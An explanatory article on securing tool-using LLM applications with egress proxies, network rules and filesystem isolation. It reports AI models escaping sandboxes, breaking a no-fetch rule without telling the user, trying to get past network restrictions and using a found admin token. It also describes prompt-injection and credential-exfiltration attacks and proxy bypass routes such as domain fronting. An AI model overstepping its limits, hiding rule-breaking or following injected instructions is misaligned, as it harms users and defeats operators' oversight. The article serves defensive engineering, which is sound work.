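# Network egress control and filesystem isolation for tool-using LLM applications

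## What can a tool-using LLM application reach, and what needs protecting?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a web page, read a file or query a database on its own. Developers add those abilities by building an application around the model and giving it tools, which are functions that the application lets the model call. Libraries such as LangChain and LlamaIndex supply ready-made tools and the code that connects them to a model. The application often runs on a server, and its tools use the server's own access to the network and disk. Two controls limit that access from outside the application's code. Network egress control restricts the network traffic leaving the application, and filesystem isolation restricts which files the application can see or change.

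### From a tool call to a real request

A tool call is a structured message in which the model names one of the available tools and supplies its arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. The application reads the tool call, performs the operation (a database query, an HTTP request, a file write) and adds the result to the conversation. The model may then make another tool call, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason.

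When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the model outputs the name of a fetching tool and an address, and the application's code opens the connection. Other machines on the network receive this as a request from the application's server. Similarly, when the application opens a file, the operating system checks the permissions of the account that runs the application, regardless of who typed the question or whether a model chose the path.

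Microsoft, in its security guidance for the Agent Framework library, warns that the model can call any function it is given and choose the arguments, and advises developers to treat those arguments as untrusted input. By default, the framework runs tools without asking the user for approval. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user of a computer, the tools to system calls (the requests by which programs ask for privileged operations), and the surrounding application to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which decides what to allow. A real kernel enforces its rules from a level that ordinary programs cannot alter, but all four agents in the study enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. Those agents were general-purpose assistants running in environments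 their users control, but a server application has the same weakness if its only checks on URLs and paths are in its own code.

Anthropic runs its web search, web fetch and code execution tools on its own infrastructure, so their requests do not start inside the customer's network. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool-use traffic goes to tools that developers write and run themselves.

### A document assistant with four tools

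Take a company that runs a document assistant for its staff on a rented cloud server. Employees upload contracts, reports and letters, many of them written by outsiders, and ask questions about them. The assistant has four tools:

- `fetch_url` retrieves a web page.
- `read_file` opens an uploaded document.
- `run_python` runs code that the model writes, for calculations and charts.
- `crm_lookup` finds a record in the customer database.

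All four run in one process under one operating-system account, and the developers have placed no restrictions outside that process. The process can therefore reach much more than the job requires.

| Within reach | Through which tools | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | `fetch_url`, `run_python` | Any public site, including one that an attacker runs to collect data |
| Internal services | `fetch_url`, `run_python` | Admin pages, dashboards and APIs, some of which trust any caller on the company network |
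| The metadata service | `fetch_url` in some configurations, `run_python` | Facts about the server, and temporary cloud credentials |
| Environment variables | `run_python`, often `read_file` | API keys, database passwords, internal addresses |
| The whole disk, as far as the account's permissions go | `read_file`, `run_python` | Other people's uploads, configuration files, the application's own code |
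| The customer database | `crm_lookup`, `run_python` | Customer records, open to change if the credential permits writing |

`run_python` appears in every row. Code running inside the process can open its own connections and files and use any password it finds there, so restricting the other three tools achieves little while `run_python` is unrestricted.

The metadata service is probably the least familiar entry. It is an internal cloud endpoint that provides a machine with information about itself and can supply the machine's credentials. A backup script, for example, can use it to get a temporary key to the company's cloud storage, so developers don't have to keep a password on disk. The service commonly sits at a link-local address, which is valid only on the local network segment, so software on the server can contact it directly but an outsider cannot. *Use instance metadata to manage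 your EC2 instance*, an AWS page about Amazon's virtual cloud servers, warns that neither authentication nor cryptography protects the data and that potentially any software on the machine can view it.

The credentials from the metadata service carry whatever permissions the company has attached to the server's role, according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*. They are temporary, but AWS issues replacements at least five minutes before the old ones expire, so an intruder who keeps access to the service can request the new ones. The same page warns about services that make HTTP calls on someone's behalf, such as web proxies and HTML validators. `fetch_url` is also such a service, though how easily it could obtain credentials depends on which version of the metadata service the server accepts.

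Environment variables are named values that a process receives when it starts, and many developers keep secrets in them. In early 2026, SecurityWeek reported two flaws in Chainlit, a framework for building chat applications that integrates with LangChain. Versions before 2.9.4 let attackers read arbitrary files on the server and send requests to internal services or metadata endpoints. Zafran, the security company that found the flaws, warned that the exposed environment variables could contain "API keys, credentials, internal file paths, internal IPs, and ports". Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainlit Security Flaws Highlight Infrastructure Risks in AI Apps* noted that credentials in such variables may give access to storage services and databases. It placed both flaws in the backend services rather than the AI logic, so attackers did not have to fool a model to exploit them.

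Code execution in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, is the Anthropic product most similar to the document assistant. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, all the code runs on Anthropic's servers, and the work before launch went into protecting the company's own infrastructure and isolating customers from one another. Claude.ai has a separate container with a filesystem that lasts only for one session, which the document assistant lacks. Much of the other published evidence concerns coding agents on developers' laptops, where personal files and keys are at risk.

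### Prompt injection, SSRF and path traversal

Prompt injection is text that reaches the model as content and makes it follow an attacker's instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. A supplier's PDF could attack the document assistant in the same way, with a hidden sentence telling it to send customer records to an outside address.

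The trick works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the document as one run of text and only predicts what comes next. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the older term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. He advises assuming the worst case, which is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. For the document assistant, that is everything in the table. The same hidden sentence could make a chatbot with no tools give a bad answer, but could not make it send a request anywhere. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in the American non-profit's public catalogue of software weaknesses, likewise describes the consequences as depending on what the model is connected to.

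Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a server send a request to an address the attacker chose, often one that only the server can reach. For example, someone might give the assistant a link to an internal admin page, which `fetch_url` then retrieves. The weakness is much older than language models, but MITRE's *CWE-918* rates it as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning products. Its examples include an LLM toolkit that attackers exploited in April 2026 to scan for open ports.

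LangChain's JavaScript library had a version of the problem in its web crawler. OSV's *CVE-2026-26019*, from a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes how the crawler fetched links to metadata services or private addresses if a crawled page included them. An attacker only had to control the content of one page. The maintainers added a filter, but such checks inside a library are easy to get subtly wrong. NVD's *CVE-2026-27795*, from the US government's vulnerability database, records that the same crawler checked the initial address but then followed redirects automatically. For users who could not upgrade at once, the advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-26019* suggested running the crawler on a network without access to metadata or internal services, which is a control outside the application.

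Path traversal, the equivalent for files, uses a file path to reach a file outside the intended directory. In most operating systems, two dots stand for the parent directory, so if the assistant looks for documents in `/data/uploads` and accepts the name `../payroll/salaries.csv`, it opens a file in a neighbouring folder. MITRE's *CWE-22* notes that a full path starting from the root of the disk can have the same effect. LangChain has had this flaw too. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34070*, several functions for loading saved prompts read files from whatever path a configuration specified, so an attacker who could influence the configuration could read files on the server. The functions checked only the file extension, and they accepted JSON and YAML, two common formats for configuration files. Version 1.2.22 fixed the flaw.

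In an ordinary web application, SSRF and path traversal are bugs that let an attacker use a feature to reach more than its developers intended. In a tool-using LLM application, `fetch_url` and `read_file` are designed to act on an address or path the model supplies, and prompt injection lets an outsider influence that choice. MITRE's catalogue already includes an example from an LLM integration framework, where prompt injection forced the service to retrieve an arbitrary URL.

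### Who causes the harm, and what it consists of

Anthropic distinguishes three sources of harm: attackers, users and the model itself. A user may be malicious or careless. LangChain's *Security policy* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete files that should be kept, or to read files with sensitive contents. In the document assistant, an employee might ask for a colleague's appraisal. The model may also take a harmful step that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its models "helpfully" escape a sandbox (an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a process can reach) to finish a task. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around a restriction.

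The sources can be hard to tell apart in practice. In a test at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, seemingly routine instructions that included reading a file of cloud credentials and sending the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The test used one well-made prompt, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general. Because the instructions came from a legitimate user, defences that look for a departure from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the file out of reach. A server may not have such a file, but it may well have a metadata service and environment variables that offer the same sort of secret.

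Whoever causes it, the harm takes one of three forms:

- **Disclosure** is the release of information to someone who should not have it: customer records, another employee's documents, or a password that opens something else.
- **Alteration** covers changing and deleting data, and also overwriting a program or library so that the server later runs an attacker's code. LangChain advises developers to assume that a model holding a database credential may do anything the credential allows, deletion included. The name `crm_lookup` suggests reading only, but if its password permits writing, `run_python` can write.
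- **Use of the server as a stepping stone** means directing it against other machines. An attacker can have it probe the internal network, or attack strangers who will then see the company's address as the origin. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1516* describes both uses of an older flaw in a LangChain component for web research.

It is uncertain how often any of this happens. The software-security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks for LLM applications, for the third year running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* noted relatively few recorded cases. SC World's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that third place went to excessive agency, which is roughly when an AI system can do more than its task requires. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement more than a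 count of attacks. Some attacks may also go unrecorded, since Anthropic observes that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised call.

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several controls against the same harm, so that the failure of any one of them isn't enough to cause it. LangChain recommends this because no security technique is perfect, and suggests combining read-only permissions with a sandbox. The controls must fail independently for this to work. Two checks inside the assistant's process are little better than one against an attacker who gets `run_python` to interfere with that process. AWS's *Design principles* for AI agents make the related point that the agent itself "is not a trust boundary."

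The controls outside the application fall into four families, which broadly match the restrictions on network, filesystem and credentials that Anthropic lists in its guidance on deploying agents:

- An egress proxy is an intermediary that outgoing traffic must pass through, and it refuses every destination that is not on a list.
- Network rules block the way to internal addresses and the metadata service.
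- A restricted view of the filesystem leaves a tool only the files and directories it needs.
- Separate credentials give each tool only the rights that its own task requires.

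## Why are filters, instructions and approval prompts not enough?

Most applications have some built-in protection. The library checks a URL or path before a tool acts on it. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, forbids certain actions. Some products also ask a person to approve risky steps. The case for adding controls outside the application is that a model reading untrusted text will sometimes make the call an attacker wants, and the built-in protections will miss some of those calls. An outside control can refuse them without having to detect an attack.

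There is good evidence that prompt injection still works, though its success rates are falling fast. Evidence on how well filters, instructions and approval prompts work is patchier. Network egress control and filesystem isolation help only when an attack needs a destination or file that the policy forbids.

### How often injected instructions work

In May 2026 Anthropic reported how often prompt injection succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time. An attacker who made 100 attempts, adjusting to the results so far, succeeded around 5–6% of the time. Anthropic published newer figures with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, using different tests. The last column below is calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming that every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

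| Model and test | Single attempts | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan agent benchmark | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
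| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5, browser, no added safeguards | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios within 10 | 41 of 129 |
| Opus 5, browser, auto mode on | 0% | 0 of 129 scenarios within 10 | 0 |

For Opus 4.7, the calculation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, well above the measured 5–6%. Rounding could explain this gap, because a true rate of 0.05% or 0.06% would round to 0.1% and produce 5–6%. Rounding can't explain the gaps in the GPT-5.6, coding and browser rows, so the successes there must cluster, with attacks succeeding repeatedly in some scenarios and almost never in others.

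Successful attacks cluster in certain applications, so a developer needs to know whether theirs is one of the vulnerable ones. In the coding test, fewer than one attempt in 170 worked, yet about a third of the scenarios were compromised at least once. An attacker can also reuse a message that works. Anthropic gives the example of a single email, sent to a thousand inboxes, that compromises every agent asked to summarise them.

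The tests are in some ways harsher than real attacks. The attacker could practise on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt. But the attacker in the coding tests had practised on earlier models, so one trained against Opus 5 itself might do better.

The browser result with auto mode is the most encouraging, and The Decoder covered it under the optimistic title *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. No attack worked in 129 scenarios, though by the rule of three that is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. Auto mode adds two safeguards to the model, one that inspects incoming tool results for injections and one that blocks dangerous outgoing calls. Anthropic offers auto mode in its own products, so a developer who calls the model from LangChain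 would presumably have to build something comparable.

Models kept getting better at resisting injection after July. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, as its most robust model yet on the external injection benchmark. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported. But when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused openly malicious requests least often of the models compared, so resistance to hidden instructions doesn't guarantee resistance to a malicious user.

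Much depends on the model a developer picks. In Anthropic's July comparison, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, another version of OpenAI's model, 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, but OpenAI's own results are consistent with this. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks typed directly into the chat but failed more often against attacks arriving through tools and external content, which the document assistant receives all day.

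### Filters inside the library

An in-library filter is code with fixed rules, so it doesn't fail unpredictably the way a model can. But it protects only the code paths that call it.

Suppose the document assistant's developers add a check to `fetch_url` that refuses internal addresses. A colleague later adds a feature that converts saved web pages to PDFs, using a library that downloads images itself. Those downloads bypass the check because they don't go through `fetch_url`. The LangChain crawler had a smaller version of this gap, since it checked the initial address but not the redirects it then followed.

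A check can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, the agent read the folder's settings at startup, and those settings could launch a program. The trust question worked as designed. Anthropic fixed this by waiting to read the settings until the user had answered.

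A filter may also approve one machine or file while another component opens a different one. This can happen when each resolves the same URL or path separately. Anthropic encountered the filesystem version of this problem in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file or folder. If the software validates a path before resolving its symbolic links, a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it.

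The general fix is to resolve the text, check the result, and then use exactly that result. This is straightforward when one team controls every step from check to use. But an application built with LangChain or LlamaIndex often passes the URL to a third-party component that resolves it again, and whoever wrote the filter may not control how.

None of this helps once a tool runs arbitrary code, since `run_python` can open a connection without calling `fetch_url`. Scanning each program for forbidden addresses before running it can miss them, because a program can assemble an address while it runs. Something outside the process therefore has to enforce the rule.

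This part of the case rests on reasoning and individual flaws, without a measured failure rate for filters. It is also much stronger for some applications than for others. A program with one fetching tool, no code execution and a carefully written filter is much safer than the document assistant. For that program, an outside control mainly protects against a mistake in the filter or risks from a feature added later.

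### Written instructions

The easiest protection to add is an instruction telling the model what to avoid. Developers of coding agents commonly put such instructions in a rules file stored with the code. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare a rules file with an enforced gate. Dhuri pre-registered the study by depositing the hypotheses and analysis code in an archive before running the experiment.

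Dhuri built small software projects and gave them to coding agents with their permission prompts switched off. Three agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) met four kinds of temptation:

- a service refused a request, while a documented older route, marked as off limits, would have completed the job;
- the agent's own token no longer worked, and a more powerful one lay in a nearby file, along with instructions for a destructive admin operation;
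- some content in the project told the agent to send its token to another address;
- a file recommended an invented software package that the task didn't need.

Each agent faced these temptations with no rules file, with a rules file that included a rule about the temptation, and with a neutral file of similar length. For the temptations that involved web requests, Dhuri also placed a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden ones, without using a model, and blocked and logged any match.

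With the gate in place, agents tried something forbidden in 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. In 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate, 7 forbidden requests reached the service, which rejected 3 of them.

Dhuri's results don't show whether the rules file works, because a script error kept the gate on in the runs with the file and the runs without it, so the file was never tested alone. A difference of 3 to 2 means nothing in such a small sample anyway. The gate's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, since Dhuri knew every forbidden request in advance and could list it.

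In all 5 runs without the rules file, OpenCode used the powerful token it had found. In 5 runs with a rule against using credentials it had not been given for the task, no found token reached the service. The rule probably changed the agent's behaviour, but in one of those runs the agent broke it by trying an admin token on the destructive operation, and the gate stopped the attempt.

The other result comes from ordinary programming tasks, where the file contained two rules that happened to clash. Agents had to implement exactly what the task asked, but they also had to make certain operations require a unique key from the caller, so that an accidental repeat would do no harm. Codex CLI applied the key rule to operations that the task had not mentioned, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Three other agents were given the same file, and their scores changed by less than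 2.5 points. Dhuri accepts that Codex CLI's reading was defensible. Models also have to interpret security rules in a system prompt, so a developer who switches models may get a different interpretation.

Instructions can still have a large effect. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the existing code, instead of an outdated instruction file, from 4.2% to 91.4%. But enforcement worked better in another study Dhuri cites, on a system called ContextCov, where agents complied 88.3% of the time when checks outside the model applied the rules and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

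A model may also break a rule with no attacker involved. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that a near-final version of Opus 5 had fetched a web page with a command-line tool after being told not to. The model had considered the rule and decided that it didn't apply, and it didn't tell the user. An earlier version tried to get around a sandbox's network restrictions but failed because the sandbox didn't have the weakness the model was trying to exploit. Anthropic saw attempts to get past safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, but a service that makes many calls could still see some.

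### Approval by a person

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely and asked the user for approval before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and a perfectly careful reviewer might approve just as many requests. The figure doesn't separate harmful requests from the rest. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more, which suggests that they had stopped judging single steps and were watching the overall direction. Anthropic expects supervision to get harder as agents write longer commands and work in groups.

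Approval prompts are less useful in server applications than in coding agents. A programmer can usually read a command and see what it would do, but an employee asking about a contract probably can't judge a page of Python. Anthropic came to the same conclusion about the office workers who use Cowork, so it put the code in a virtual machine with fixed limits. If the assistant processes documents overnight, nobody is available to approve its actions.

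A classifier, a model trained to sort actions into safe and risky, can approve actions instead of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, it blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it lets through about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic presents it as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for the sandbox.

Both kinds of approval struggle when the harmful request comes from the user. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, the email that deceived the employee looked like a colleague asking for a small favour and included a prompt ready to paste. The theft succeeded in 24 of 25 runs (96%), compared with 0.1% for a single injection attempt on the benchmark. The tests differ in many ways, but much of the gap is probably because the request appeared to come from the user. Developers train models to follow users' instructions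 and distrust instructions found in content. The employee wanted the task done and would very likely have approved each step. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

### What inner checks can do that outer controls cannot

The inner layers are still needed because they have information that the outer ones lack. An egress proxy can detect which site the assistant is trying to reach, but usually not whether the request came from an employee or from a hidden sentence in a PDF. The document assistant, as built, opens files under a single operating system account. Only the application can identify which employee has logged in, so only it can stop someone from reading a colleague's appraisal.

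The same is true of anything harmful that uses a permitted route. If an employee asks about one customer and the model requests 5,000 records, the database receives valid queries from an authorised program. A check in `crm_lookup` could detect the mismatch. The problem also occurs with permitted destinations. Data has left Anthropic's Cowork through a domain on Anthropic's own allowlist.

Inner checks can also give the model a reason when they block a request. For example, a filter can return a message that the address is not permitted and that the user should upload the document instead. A connection blocked by a network rule may just time out, which looks the same to the model as a broken website, so it may keep trying. A bare refusal can also lead the model to look for alternatives. In one of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode sent seven forbidden requests, using four different HTTP methods and attaching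 a token to two of them, even though the reply stated that a gate had blocked the request.

Outer controls can also fail completely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a misconfigured test environment left models connected to the open internet, and the models broke into real systems.

### Which rule belongs in which layer

A rule belongs outside the application if it must hold even when an attacker controls the model and all the code it writes. Two examples are "never contact the metadata service" and "never read another application's files". A proxy or an operating system can apply these rules because doing so doesn't require knowing what the user wanted.

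Rules that depend on who is asking, or why, have to stay in the application's code. They include which documents each employee can access and a sensible limit on customer records per question. `run_python` could get around these rules if it shared the application's process and password, so they depend on how well that tool is separated from the rest of the application.

The system prompt is a good place for preferences that do little harm if the model occasionally ignores them, such as which sources to consult first. It can also repeat the hard rules, so that the model wastes fewer calls on requests that will fail. Approval prompts are worth keeping for a few actions that are hard to undo and easy to understand, such as deleting a customer's record or emailing someone outside the company, where the person can see exactly what will happen and has a reason to care.

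## How does a deny-by-default egress proxy work?

When `fetch_url` needs a page, it sends a request to the egress proxy, which checks the destination against its allowlist, the list of destinations the policy permits. Under a deny-by-default policy, the proxy connects only to destinations on that list, so an attacker gains nothing by registering a new domain unknown to security companies.

The control fails mainly when a program finds a route around the proxy, or when data goes somewhere other than the hostname the proxy checked.

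### One HTTPS request

Suppose an employee asks the document assistant about a statute, and the model calls `fetch_url` with a page on `www.legislation.gov.uk`. Because the address begins with `https`, the program and the site will encrypt their traffic using the TLS protocol. The proxy must therefore decide whether to allow the connection based on what the program sends before encryption starts.

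1. `fetch_url` opens a connection to the proxy and sends a CONNECT request, a short plain-text message with the hostname and port it wants.
2. The proxy compares the hostname with its rules. If no rule permits it, the proxy returns 403 Forbidden, the standard HTTP refusal.
3. If a rule permits the hostname, the proxy finds the site's IP address through DNS, the system that translates hostnames into addresses. It connects to the site and reports success to `fetch_url`, which now has a tunnel to the site.
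4. `fetch_url` starts the TLS handshake through the tunnel. Its first message normally repeats the hostname in readable form, because a server with many sites needs the name to choose the right certificate. This field is the Server Name Indication (SNI), and the proxy can check it too.
5. After the handshake, the proxy passes encrypted data in both directions without being able to read it.

GitHub built a deny-by-default firewall, the Agentic Workflow Firewall, for AI agents that run in GitHub Actions, its service for automated building and testing. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the main component is Squid, a widely used open-source proxy. Squid checks each request against the block rules first, then the allow rules, and refuses any request that matches neither. An administrator can therefore allow a whole domain and still block one of its subdomains.

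A program that isn't set up to use a proxy starts the TLS handshake without sending a CONNECT request, so a control along the route must get the domain name from the SNI. AWS filters this way in its design for AgentCore, a service that hosts agents and gives them a browser and a code interpreter. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) explains that the firewall has to let the program open a TCP connection before the SNI arrives. The guide therefore warns against a stricter default setting that would drop the opening packet.

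Blocked requests also fail differently in the two designs. A program that sends CONNECT to a proxy promptly gets a 403, while AWS tells customers to expect blocked sites to time out or return a connection error. On AgentCore, a 403 from a permitted site usually comes from that site's own bot detection, and only the firewall's log can confirm whether the firewall blocked the request.

### Forcing traffic through the proxy

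Developers usually configure a program to use a proxy by setting environment variables such as `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`. Python's built-in `urllib` reads them, and Apache Magpie, an open-source project, routes its Python tools' traffic through an allowlisting proxy this way. But a program can ignore these variables, and code that the model writes for `run_python` can delete them.

A proxy that programs must choose to use is a boundary only if something else blocks direct connections. Developer Simon Willison, describing httpjail, a small tool that filters a program's web requests, notes that the proxy variables work for "well-behaving software". On Linux, httpjail can add firewall rules that deny all other network access. AWS's newer proxy product, in public preview, also requires applications to set these variables, according to AWS's *Architecture overview*.

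One way to stop programs from bypassing the proxy is to run them in a network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a process its own network interfaces and routes. Anthropic runs Claude Code's sandboxed commands in a namespace with no connection to the outside network. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the only way out is a Unix socket, a channel between programs on one machine that doesn't use the network. The socket leads to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox on the same machine. Tools such as curl and npm read the environment variables that hold the proxy's address, so they work normally once their destination is on the list of permitted hosts. Most database drivers ignore these variables, so they can't connect even to a permitted host. On macOS, which lacks network namespaces, the operating system's own sandbox blocks every connection except the one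 to the proxy.

GitHub instead uses firewall rules inside the agent's container to redirect every connection on the standard web ports to Squid, whatever destination the program intended. The setup gives up the privilege to change those rules before it starts the agent. Other rules on the host machine drop everything leaving the agent's network except traffic from Squid, traffic to Squid, and DNS queries to specified servers. If the container's rules fail to load, the host's rules still block direct connections.

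GitHub considered a network namespace without outside access but rejected it, arguing that each child process started by an MCP server (a separate program that offers tools to a model) would need its own setup. That objection seems too broad, because a child process on Linux normally inherits its parent's network namespace, which is how Anthropic's sandbox covers child processes. The objection applies better to programs that start new Docker containers, because a separate Docker service launches those. GitHub's host rules cover such containers, whereas Anthropic lists Docker as incompatible with its sandbox. The document assistant has no reason to start containers, so a namespace would suit it well.

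In a cloud network, the routing tables can do the same job. AWS places the AgentCore browser in a private subnet, a section of the network whose machines have no public addresses, and sends all its outgoing traffic through the firewall. This covers every program in the subnet without changing any of them. An administrator must also route the replies through the firewall. If a company shares one firewall between several private networks, it must list their address ranges too, because by default the domain rules cover only the firewall's own network and traffic from the others passes unfiltered.

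According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the cloud version of Cowork also uses a mandatory proxy outside the sandbox, which sandboxed code cannot reconfigure or bypass.

Forced routing should also hold when a component breaks. If Squid crashes, the agent's connections time out. Someone with full administrator rights on GitHub's host could remove the rules and let traffic through, but GitHub accepts this because such a person could already read the secrets there. Claude Code is less strict by default and runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, though an administrator can make it exit instead. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, versions of Anthropic's sandbox software before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce network restrictions if the policy listed no permitted domains, so a developer who meant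 to block all traffic could have had no network restriction.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has separate settings for network access and the filtering proxy. Both are off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, so a developer who turns on the network but forgets the proxy gives the agent unrestricted network access.

### What a hostname check can miss

The program supplies the hostname, so hostile code can supply a false one. With a CONNECT request, the proxy looks up the address itself, so the connection at least goes to a server that the permitted name resolves to. AWS's firewall checks only the name and forwards traffic to whatever address the program chose. AWS acknowledges that manipulated names could get past this check and recommends adding a DNS filter, which stops programs from looking up the addresses of unlisted sites. It also suggests IP-based rules for the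 most important blocked destinations. A DNS filter doesn't stop code that already has an address, so a proxy that does its own lookup is the better fix where a program can use one.

Even then, one server may host many sites, which makes domain fronting possible: a program names a permitted site in the unencrypted part of the exchange, then requests a different site from the same server in the encrypted part. Anthropic warns that code in its sandbox could reach unlisted hosts this way. Some large hosting networks reject requests whose names don't match, but the customer can't make them do so. A proxy can compare the names only if it decrypts the traffic.

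Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a recent TLS extension, makes hostname filtering harder. It encrypts the real hostname with a key that the site publishes through DNS. The readable SNI then contains only a general name, usually the hosting company's. A filter that relies on SNI will refuse the connection if the general name isn't on its allowlist, even when the real site is. Adding the general name to the allowlist fixes this but also permits every other site that shares the name.

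ECH is less of a problem for a proxy that receives CONNECT requests, because a non-malicious program still has to give its destination in the request. However, the proxy can't confirm that the hidden name matches that destination. Administrators can configure their DNS server to withhold the ECH keys, so ordinary programs fall back to a readable SNI. Hostile code could bring its own key, so the allowlist should still leave out the general names. ECH probably matters more for a browsing agent than for a simple `fetch_url`, because browsers are the programs most likely to use it.

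### What decryption adds and what it costs

How precise a rule can be depends on how much of the traffic the control can read.

| What the control reads | A rule it can enforce | What it can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and port | Permit one database server on one port | Different sites at the same address |
| Hostname | Permit `github.com` | Different accounts on the site, or downloads from uploads |
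| Method, path and headers, after decryption | Permit only GET requests under `github.com/myorg/` | A harmless address from one with confidential data encoded in it |

Rules based on IP addresses suit a company's own servers, whose addresses rarely change, but work badly for public websites, which often share addresses or move between them. Filtering by hostname is the usual compromise. AWS also offers ready-made categories, such as social networking, that can be matched using only the SNI.

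To read more than the hostname, the proxy has to impersonate the website. It creates a certificate in the site's name and signs it with its own certificate authority, which the sandbox must be set up to trust. GitHub's *SSL Bump*, named after Squid's term for this kind of interception, describes creating a new certificate authority for each session, valid for one day at most. `fetch_url` encrypts its request for the proxy, which reads it, applies the rules and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. An administrator can then permit one organisation's pages on `github.com` and refuse the rest. AWS's firewall can also search the body of a request for patterns that look like personal data or passwords.

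Decryption breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate for a site, a precaution called certificate pinning, because the proxy presents its own. GitHub chose Squid over a proxy designed for inspection partly for this reason, and leaves decryption off by default. Adding the new authority's certificate to the operating system also isn't always enough. Python's `requests` library, for example, normally uses its own list of trusted authorities. GitHub's interception doesn't support HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol.

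The more serious drawback is that the proxy becomes a valuable target, because it can read every password and document that passes through it. Anyone who steals the certificate authority's private key can impersonate any HTTPS site to programs that trust the authority, until its certificate expires. GitHub stores the key in a temporary folder on the host and deletes it when the session ends, but a forced shutdown may leave it behind. GitHub advises against decryption on shared infrastructure, in security-critical production systems, and when running untrusted code or AI agents.

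Anthropic's guidance differs from GitHub's and suggests a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic if hostname checks aren't enough. Much of the risk GitHub describes comes from keeping the key on the same machine as the agent. A company running the document assistant on a server can put the proxy and its key on another machine. It can also decrypt traffic only for the few sites where the path or method matters. Anthropic uses selective interception in Cowork, where a proxy inspects traffic to Anthropic's own API.

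A developer who replaces Claude Code's built-in proxy with a custom one becomes responsible for all the filtering, because Anthropic's domain lists and local address checks no longer apply to that traffic. The built-in proxy has an experimental decryption setting that lets it insert credentials, but the setting adds no content filtering.

### Writing the rules

The same entry can mean different things in different products.

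| Product | What `example.com` permits | How to include all subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | That host only | `**.example.com` |
| GitHub's firewall | That host and all its subdomains | Already included |
| AWS Network Firewall | That host only | `.example.com` |

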